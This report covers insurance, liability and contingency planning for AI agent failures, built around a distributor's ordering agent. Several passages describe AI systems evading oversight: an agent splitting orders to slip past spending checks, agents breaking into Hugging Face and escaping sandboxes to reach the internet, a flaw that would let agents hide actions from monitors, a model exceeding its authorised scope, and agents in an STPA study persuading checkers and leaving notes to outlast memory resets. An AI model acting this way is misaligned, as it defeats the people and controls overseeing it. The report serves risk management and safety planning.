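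Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might put $100 million into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If the event named in the bond occurs, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

It is hard to choose the event that triggers a bond's payout. A bond that pays when a provider is offline for 24 hours would pay nothing if the provider's agents ordered $5 million of unwanted heaters for each of 1,000 clients while the service stayed online. It could also pay $100 million for a weekend outage that cost clients very little. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Bonds are also expensive, because the trust has to hold the full amount from the start. According to Trout and colleagues, they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Some researchers hope to learn from bond prices how risky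 investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues are sceptical because developers know much more than investors do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before anyone could sell the bond.

For losses beyond all of these, CSIS proposes a federal backstop layered like the nuclear scheme. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund, then the government. CSIS suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second, and attributes these figures to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues give similar amounts for the nuclear scheme but say the proportions in their AI diagram are only illustrative, so neither report has a real estimate of how much cover AI needs.

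CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages, after a national incident database has collected enough information to set the amounts. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unfounded, because a private market will develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing.

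A government promise to pay $50 billion after an event with a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year is worth $100 million a year to the companies it protects, even if the event never happens. The promise may also make those companies less careful. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence that free government cover for terrorism has had this effect. They want the government to ask for something in return, such as premiums or security measures.

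Abraham and Sharkey's comparison with cyber insurance supports their view of ordinary losses but doesn't settle the question for very large ones. According to Trout, most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. Even without a backstop, governments would probably help after a disaster because voters would expect it. The companies involved can already count on some of that help without paying for it.

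Leung and colleagues expect private arrangements to come first and a backstop last. They predict that in the near term more insurers will limit or exclude losses from failures at AI providers, and that some industries will try insuring themselves as a group. If they are right, the distributor will at first have less cover for a shared failure, and more only later.

### Making developers pay for near misses

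All these arrangements raise money only after a disaster. Weil proposes charging developers earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect the potential catastrophe.

Let *L* be the cost of the catastrophe, *p* its chance of happening in a year, and *q* the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in court. For the developer to bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe through these lawsuits, the punitive award must be:

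award = *pL* / *q*

Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year, so the award for a near miss should be $10 billion. A developer worth just over $10 billion could pay that, but it could not pay for the catastrophe. It would gain from any safeguard that made near misses rarer or persuaded the court that the catastrophe was less likely.

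The main difficulty is that the award depends on *p*, the estimated chance of the catastrophe. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the award rises to $100 billion and the developer is judgment-proof again. If it is 1 in 100,000, the award falls to $1 billion. Experts could make a reasonable case for either estimate, and a jury would have to choose between them.

Current American law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $20 million of harm, a $10 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a developer might have to pay the whole award itself. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, report that scholars disagree about whether to limit punitive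 damages, which would make developers easier to insure, or expand them, which would make developers pay for more of the risk they create.

Developers might also hide near misses. An engineer who writes a frank account of how an agent almost disabled a power grid could cost the company $10 billion. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust liability and the rules on court evidence so that companies have less reason to hide such records. Weil's proposal would give them more reason to do so unless the law also punishes concealment heavily.

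It would work best for disasters that usually follow smaller incidents. A model that could shut down a country's hospitals by hacking them would probably break into a few computer systems first, and the owners of those systems could sue. But a near miss that hurts nobody gives no one a claim for damages, and some disasters may come without warning.

### When nobody is left to pay

Human extinction would leave no one to pay compensation or receive it, so Trout treats it as a risk that no private insurer can cover. An insurer could safely sell a policy against extinction at any price, because it would never have to pay a claim. For the same reason, it would have no financial reason to check whether its clients were careful. A law requiring developers to buy such a policy would only raise their costs.

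Charging developers in advance avoids this problem. Trout suggests that the government could collect premiums for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and charge less to developers that reduce the risk. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax, which the government could spend on safety research. Unlike a payout, the tax would affect developers' decisions before a disaster happened.

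The government would have to decide how much to charge. If it valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, far less than American agencies do, the developer of a model with a one in a million chance of causing extinction in a year should pay $8 billion that year. At one in 10 million, the charge would be $800 million. No test can yet distinguish between those two probabilities. Trout thinks prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help governments price catastrophic risks, though he says the idea needs much more work. These markets would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because people who bet on it could not collect if they were right.

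Trout also argues that work to prevent smaller catastrophes should make extinction less likely, because the risks are related. This argument is reasonable where the risks share a cause, such as poor security around a model that can design viruses. It is less convincing for an AI system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it, since it might never cause a claim that would prompt an insurer to investigate.

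## Writing and testing a contingency plan

Premiums and taxes may make a disaster less likely, but stopping an agent that is already placing bad orders takes a contingency plan. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early guide to such plans for AI developers. Its four stages (prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn) come from the way security teams handle cyberattacks. The guide covers only models that developers keep under their own control, not ones that people can download.

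More recent guides cover loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, base their advice on a literature review. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues from comparisons with stock markets, reactors and nuclear strategy. O'Brien and colleagues draw on practice in other industries and three invented incidents. The advice in these guides is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any particular plan works.

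### The event that sets off action

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds in advance. In their example, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, then lets only safety-critical customers keep using the model and moves everyone else back to the previous one.

A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and people who hear many of them stop reacting. The distributor's agent makes about two routine errors a week. The table compares two thresholds, assuming that the errors are independent and that staff notice them all.

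| Errors in a week that set off action | False alarms at the normal error rate | Chance of an alarm each week if errors double | Chance of an alarm each week if errors rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Two or three a year | 37% | 97% |
| 8 or more | One in 18 years | 5% | 78% |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for a shutdown, and the distributor can use both. At five errors, a manager could review the week's orders, and at eight the agent could stop automatically.

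The distributor also needs a threshold for totals, such as $50,000 of orders to one supplier in a day. Counting errors would not catch the split $80,000 heater order, because each of the nine small orders looked normal. The agent would have crossed the $50,000 threshold with the sixth.

Thresholds described in words are harder to apply than numerical ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by level. Level 3 is several incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses, while level 4 includes "widespread" incidents, measurable harm and signs that a system is hiding what it does. Two managers could disagree about the level of the same six incidents, and the agent would probably still be running while they argued.

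The plan should also cover events outside the company. A developer may retire a model, a supplier may report a security hole, or a government may ban a product. A plan that listed only the agent's own mistakes would not have helped an Anthropic customer in June 2026, when a government order took a model off the market.

### Who may order it

The agent places 2,000 orders worth $4 million each working day, or about $500,000 an hour. If only a director may stop it and the director is on a four-hour flight, the agent can place another $2 million of orders. An unnecessary one-hour stop delays 250 orders. The distributor should therefore let any buyer stop the agent but require a senior manager's approval to start it again.

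A contingency plan can authorize staff in advance to shut down a model. Factories have given workers similar authority for decades. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to halt the line. In one of their hypothetical incidents, a model starts hijacking customers' requests at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m., the security team has worked out that something has broken into the system, but the chief executive is asleep. The plan allows the team's leader to shut the model down without the chief executive's approval.

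Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow and respond in time, similar to the rules that halt share trading when prices fall sharply. The breakers act without waiting for human approval, and staff can reset them quickly. He adds that if a circuit breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect rather than keep running.

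If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He reasons that an adversary adapts to each measure, while an accident usually ends once someone disconnects the systems involved. But people may not know at first whether they face an adversary or an accident. The distributor's agent could have split orders because of a badly written instruction or because it had learned to avoid checks. An automatic stop suits both cases, as long as nobody resets it before finding out why the agent split the orders.

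### Restrict, roll back, suspend or withdraw

A company that can only switch its agent on or off may hesitate to switch it off over a small problem. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list milder responses. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use a model, remove some of its abilities, or forbid some uses. It can also combine these, for example by limiting most customers' use but not that of emergency services. The table gives the distributor's equivalents.

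| Response | What the distributor does | What it must have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Limits the agent to regular suppliers or to orders under $2,000 | Limits in the payment system that staff can change quickly |
| Roll back | Returns to the previous version of the model | A version that the developer still offers |
| Suspend | Switches the agent off for a time | Clerks or a second model |
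| Withdraw | Stops using the agent for good | Another way of ordering, and its own copy of the records |

Restrictions are easier to apply if the company has already worked out what the agent needs. Stix and colleagues suggest reviewing where a system runs, what it can affect and what it has permission to do, then removing every permission the task doesn't require. They prefer this to judging a model's abilities and tendencies, which researchers still understand poorly. The distributor can follow that advice without knowing how the model works.

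OpenAI used two of these responses in April 2025. On Friday the 25th, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no rule for when such an impression should delay a release.

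Rolling back was fairly easy because the old version still existed and the new one was three days old. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that in earlier cases, Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that developers will be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built on.

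None of these steps undoes what an agent has already done. When the distributor suspends its agent, someone also has to cancel the bad orders that suppliers haven't yet shipped. The plan should name that person, because suppliers may charge a lot for a cancellation that would have been free two days earlier.

### The fallback

Suppose the distributor suspends its agent and ten clerks take over. Each can place 80 orders a day, so together they place 800 of the 2,000 orders the company needs each day. The backlog grows by 1,200 orders a day and, after 13 working days, reaches 15,600 orders worth about $31 million.

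| Fallback | Orders a day | Orders waiting after 13 working days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26,000 |
| Ten clerks | 800 | 15,600 |
| Ten clerks who combine orders in pairs | Equal to 1,600 | 5,200 |
| Twenty-five clerks | 2,000 | 0 |
| Ten clerks for two days, then a second model | 800, then 2,000 | 2,400 |

Twenty-five clerks would keep up, but the extra fifteen, at $60,000 each, would cost $900,000 a year, more than twice the price of the agent. Combining orders costs almost nothing if suppliers accept it. A second model is worth paying for if suspensions are common enough. Suppose one waiting order in ten loses a sale that would have made a $500 profit. The suspension then costs $780,000 with ten clerks and $120,000 with a second model. If it happens once in ten years, the second model saves $66,000 a year on average, so the distributor should be willing to spend up to that much a year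 to keep it tested and ready.

The backlog will also remain after the suspension ends. If the clerks check all 15,600 waiting orders by hand, they will need another 19 or 20 working days. Letting the agent place them all at once would be faster but risky, because the distributor may no longer need much of what it wanted two weeks earlier. The agent should instead recalculate the orders from current stock.

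A suspension of about this length happened in June 2026. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on Wednesday 1 July, after customers had lost 13 working days of access, counting that Wednesday and the 19 June holiday.

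According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was issued because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's own assessment was that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same, but the company had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. It nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

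None of this has anything to do with an agent that orders heaters. The distributor could have run its agent perfectly and still lost the agent. It would have had no claim against the vendor under terms like Anthropic's, and an insurance policy that pays when an agent makes a mistake wouldn't have helped.

The 13-day suspension was easier on most customers than its length might suggest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. A company that had relied on the same model for a year might have had no other version ready. Switching to a rival developer's newer model might not have helped. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An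 older model that the distributor has already tested is probably the safer fallback.

Better preparation might also have allowed a milder response. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have kept serving US citizens. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that developers and their customers now consider whether they need controls that check who is using a model.

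### Telling others

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers warn customers in order of need, so that a hospital hears before a company that uses the model to write advertisements. They also want developers to alert government agencies and any rivals whose models may have the same flaw.

The distributor's list is shorter. It starts with suppliers, who can hold suspicious orders before shipping them, followed by its bank, the vendor and any customers whose deliveries will be late. The insurer also belongs near the top, because many policies require prompt notice and a late report can give the insurer a reason to refuse the claim. The plan should include telephone numbers that work outside office hours, because staff may have to make the calls on a Friday evening.

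Working out whom to tell can take much longer than stopping the system. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing what its models had done elsewhere. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The distributor can shorten such a review by recording every supplier website its agent visits.

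### Conditions for restarting

A company that is losing sales every day will want to believe it has fixed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend extensive tests before a restart, ideally with outsiders taking part. They also want contracts to excuse developers from their availability promises during a serious incident, so that developers don't restart too early to keep those promises.

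The distributor could write its condition as a number. If it replays 3,000 old large orders and the repaired agent splits none, it can be 95% confident that the agent will split fewer than one in 1,000 future large orders, provided those resemble the old ones. If it replays 300 and the agent splits none, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below one in 100.

Gruetzemacher adds that nobody should lift emergency measures before removing the cause, since the danger would return. He recommends bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode" first. In this mode, the distributor could let the agent propose orders for a week while clerks approve them. But ten clerks could check all 2,000 orders a day only if checking an order took less than half as long as placing one.

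Fable 5 came back under agreed conditions. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic promised stronger safeguards and closer cooperation with the government, including earlier access to powerful new models and quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards. The restored service also has a new filter, which blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer whose agent writes code would have needed to test the agent again before relying on it.

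Developers have set vaguer conditions for their own pauses. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) said it slowed down in August because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. It had paused some training for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber risk.

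OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for longer. On 18 August, it said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later, explaining in *Path to Astra* that new safety and security requirements were in place. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders had no published figure to check it against.

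The pause was expensive, though its full cost is unknown. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Before restarting this time, it ran a more concrete test, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October.

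OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A restart condition would be more convincing if it required that verification first.

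In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also held back a finished product, shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For the distributor, this is the same fault as an agent that gets around its spending rule. Holding back a model before release disrupts customers much less than withdrawing one they already use.

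Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had taken similar steps, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Drills

The distributor's fallback depends on an untested guess that a clerk can place 80 orders a day. If clerks who haven't ordered anything for a year manage only 50, the backlog after 13 working days would be 19,500 orders instead of 15,600. A one-day drill would reveal this but delay about 1,200 orders. The distributor could also have the clerks place the orders for one product line every month, which would delay fewer orders and keep the clerks in practice. Gruetzemacher lists the loss of such skills as one way people could gradually lose control over AI systems.

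A drill should test the decision to stop the agent as well as the fallback. The company could tell a manager on a Friday evening that the agent has spent $60,000 with one supplier, then time how long the agent keeps running. Marsh McLennan's study of cyber defences gives some support for such drills.

Governments have begun to run exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. In the scenario, the state had funded the model's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model for download, and the ministers lost most of their influence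 over the outcome.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They also had to rely on what the developer told them about its own model. Three sessions with an invented scenario can't show how a government would perform in a real crisis, but the lack of a threshold is a fact about existing plans. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They recommend that developers agree on how to escalate a warning and practise it regularly.

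### What governments have planned

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing doesn't specify which systems officials should shut down. For the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

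Gruetzemacher goes furthest in describing what a government might do. He sorts responses into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects at most one data centre, and the developer can usually handle it alone.
- **Class 1** shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the internet.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity, across a wide area.

A Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for a threat to humanity's control of its own future, and generally wouldn't let an automatic system order it, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He also wants governments to secure food, medicines and backup power beforehand, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect it to do less harm. Similarly, a manager at the distributor who has a tested fallback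 has less reason to leave an agent they doubt running.

Most of this is still theoretical. Gruetzemacher admits that an AI system could spread to ordinary consumer devices that a government can't easily switch off. His plan also needs countries to cooperate, but Shamir and colleagues report that negotiations between governments were too slow even in an exercise.

### Who can enforce a promise to pause

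Lenders who finance a power station write conditions into the loan. If the owner breaks one, the lenders can refuse the next instalment or demand repayment. They often choose not to, since stopping a half-built station endangers their own money, but the owner knows that they could. An AI developer that promises to pause under certain conditions usually makes that promise to the public, which can't withhold funding if the developer breaks it.

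A company can withdraw a promise to pause AI development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included one that applied if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but the third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

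The exception has a serious reason behind it, because if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from companies that take less care. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers who withdrew models for safety might fall behind those who didn't. But the exception removes the pledge to stop when competition is closest, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to take risks. If every developer adopts the same exception and several are equally advanced, none of them has to stop.

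The title of the newsletter Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work voluntarily later in the year. But those pauses followed embarrassing failures and lasted days or weeks. They don't show that a developer would stop for six months because of a risk that had not yet caused harm.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest making response plans binding through penalties or law, and note that American nuclear and chemical plants must already submit emergency or security plans to the authorities. Some AI laws now make parts of such plans binding. Stix and colleagues note that California's SB 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that large developers must identify, respond to and report. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.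 They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

This means someone can enforce a developer's promise to pause, provided that the promise is in the framework. But the penalty is small. If a pause cost a developer $100 million a week, a $1 million fine would equal the cost of pausing for less than two hours. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

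The European Union's rules go further. Under its code of practice for general-purpose models, developers are expected to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither set of rules requires a developer to keep its customers' businesses running while it does so.

The US government's order in June 2026 was far more forceful than any of these penalties, since Anthropic suspended Fable 5 the same day. But Anthropic and its customers had no published threshold showing what would trigger the order or end it. An agreement for AI, modelled on Sizewell C's rule for cost overruns, could name the test result that requires a pause, the official who orders it and the independent tester who must approve the restart. Large customers could ask for the same terms. Today's contracts let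 a developer suspend its service for safety reasons but rarely require it to.

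## Preparing for failures nobody has listed

Even a well-rehearsed contingency plan covers only events that someone thought of. Before June 2026, probably few companies had planned for a government order that would take away their AI model on a Friday evening. A failure is unanticipated if nobody had listed that kind of failure when the system went into use.

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) between risk, where people can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. The distributor's routine errors are a risk, because its records show that about one order in 5,000 goes wrong. The distributor can also imagine its agent breaking into a supplier's website, but it has no records to estimate the odds from. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. With an unanticipated failure, the distributor doesn't even have a description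 of what might happen.

Some economists think Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty matters little in practice, because anyone making a decision can put a number on their beliefs. Insurers can do this for the break-in, but they may disagree widely. Suppose an optimistic insurer puts the chance at 0.5% a year, a pessimistic one puts it at 8%, and both expect a loss of $5 million. With a $250,000 retention and 65% of premiums going to claims, the optimist would charge about $37,000 and the pessimist about $585,000. Nobody can tell from past records which estimate is right, so a cautious insurer will charge the higher price or refuse to offer cover.

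Insurers can't estimate the probability or cost of a failure nobody has anticipated, and they can't write a clause that names it. Percentile reserves fail for a similar reason, because the simulation treats any event missing from the list as impossible. The distributor calculated that $5.3 million would cover its losses in 99% of years. If there is also a 3% chance each year of an $8 million failure that nobody has listed, the reserve covers only 96% of years. It then falls short four times as often as the managers believe, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

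Insurers sometimes cover causes that nobody listed. An "all risks" policy on a warehouse pays for damage from any cause it doesn't exclude. Insurers can sell it because the damage can't exceed the value of the warehouse, and because decades of claims data include losses that were once unexpected. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call the lack of such data the core problem in insuring AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that escape human control. There is no accepted way to break such an event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

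The distributor can estimate how often new kinds of incident will occur. A method by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses the share of past incidents that were the only one of their kind. If the distributor has recorded 60 incidents and six were one of a kind, about one in ten future incidents should be of a new kind. This helps somewhat in judging how much management reserve to hold, but the method doesn't estimate how much such an incident would cost. A new model may also produce new kinds of incident faster than the old one did.

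### What clean tests can't rule out

Tests can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only common ones. If a failure has probability *p* on each order, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave reasonably possible:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, the 500,000 orders that the distributor places each year would include 150 failures.

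| Clean tests | Failures that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 a year |
| 100,000 | 15 a year |
| 1.5 million | 1 a year |
| 75 million | 1 in 50 years |

The severe failure happens about once in 50 years, so ruling out anything more frequent would take 150 years' worth of test orders.

Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. If a failure depends on the layout of a supplier's catalogue, and the 10,000 test orders came from only 100 catalogues, the distributor has effectively run closer to 100 tests than 10,000. The failure rate could then be as high as about 3%.

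Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. A tester who checks only prices and quantities will pass an order whose covering message gives the supplier a customer's private telephone number. A clean test therefore means only that nothing the tester checked went wrong.

### Analysing the whole system

Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before an accident. The method's manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Many older methods examine how each component of a system could break. They would probably have missed the distributor's split heater order, because nothing broke. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), STPA can uncover causes such as mistaken assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

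An STPA has four steps. Analysts at the distributor would begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as wasted money, leaked customer data and empty shelves. They would then name the conditions that could lead to each loss. For example, the agent might commit the company to more stock than it can sell, so the whole system needs a rule that the agent must never do this.

Next, they would draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set the agent's instructions, the agent sends orders, the payment system accepts or rejects them, and any buyer can stop the agent. The vendor can change the model the agent runs on. The diagram also shows the information that flows back, such as the daily order report and the warehouse's stock count. A missing arrow often indicates a risk. For example, if nobody tells the buyers when the vendor has changed the model, they can't know when to watch more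 closely.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each action in the diagram could be unsafe. The table shows this for two actions.

| How the action becomes unsafe | The agent places an order | A buyer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it when needed | Heaters run out before winter | Bad orders continue |
| It causes harm | Small orders add up to $80,000 of unwanted stock | The agent halts after cancelling an order but before replacing it |
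| The timing or sequence is wrong | The order goes out before the warehouse corrects its stock count | Suppliers have already shipped the goods |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A repeating order continues after sales fall | Someone restarts the agent before finding the fault |

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. A buyer might stop the agent too late because the report arrives the next morning, because it counts errors but not total spending, or because the buyer fears blame for empty shelves. The buyer might also wrongly believe that stopping the agent cancels the orders it has already sent. Each cause needs a different repair, such as an hourly spending total, written authority to stop the agent, or a list of orders to cancel. The analysts can make these repairs without predicting what would lead the model to order too much.

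### What the STPA studies found

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar case in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. A scheduling agent moves a meeting that clashes with the user's medical appointment, then reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and sending the email is part of the agent's job.

The results of the analysis become rules, and software separate from the agent checks each action against them before the agent can take it. The rules forbid some actions, require others, allow safe ones and send doubtful ones to a person. The distributor could forbid messages to suppliers that contain customer data, require a stock update after every order, allow repeat orders from regular suppliers, and ask a buyer to approve the first order from a new one.

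Doshi and colleagues tested this idea in a mathematical model. A program that searches for violations quickly found ways for private data to leak when the rules were absent. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than passing a batch of tests, because the program checked every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. But the result covers only the tools in the model and assumes that someone has correctly labelled which data are private. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the checking software for a real agent.

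Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. The analysis found several routes to this loss that involve people as much as software:

- Staff see an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent.
- The agent persuades the person who checks its work that a suspicious result is harmless.
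- The agent leaves notes for itself in files it is allowed to write, and finds them after the company has reset its memory.

Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these, and did not compare it with an ordinary discussion among experts, so we can't tell from the study how much the method adds. Mylius also used a published scenario instead of a company's real systems. Some evidence of practical value comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, one of the two people who reported this result also co-wrote the STPA manual, and it is easier to see that an incident was preventable after it has happened.

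Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside an imaginary developer, which they pieced together from real companies' public documents. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late because the warning gets stuck in a queue or the company's procedure takes too long. The public documents also named someone who could expand an AI system's use, but nobody who could scale it back. Companies may have such a person without saying so.

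Another of their methods is to look for safeguards that weaken even when everyone does their job. Staff add exceptions to the agent's restrictions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more work in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety. A new model can also weaken safeguards overnight, because staff set the alarms for the old one. The distributor's threshold of five errors a week, for example, is based on an agent that normally makes about two.

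Carlucci and colleagues had no operating records to confirm these results, so a company would still have to check them. They say other analysts could reasonably draw the diagram differently and get a different list. STPA adds some failures to the list, but nobody can tell from a finished analysis how many are still missing.

Mylius suggests that AI systems could do much of this laborious work, but the AI tool that does the analysis can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards that include a misleading system description that distorts the results, and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors. If the distributor uses the model behind its ordering agent to look for the agent's weaknesses, the model may miss the same problems in the analysis that it misses when placing orders.

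### Imagining the failure first

A cheaper exercise is the premortem, a term from the psychologist Gary Klein. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down how it happened. The distributor could ask its buyers to imagine that it is next March and the agent has cost the company $5 million. People who would hesitate to criticise a plan may speak more freely when asked to explain its failure.

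If two teams list possible failures separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 failures, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures that exist, there are about 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults their reviewers overlooked. The number missing is probably higher than five, because both teams will think of the obvious failures and tend to miss the strange ones.

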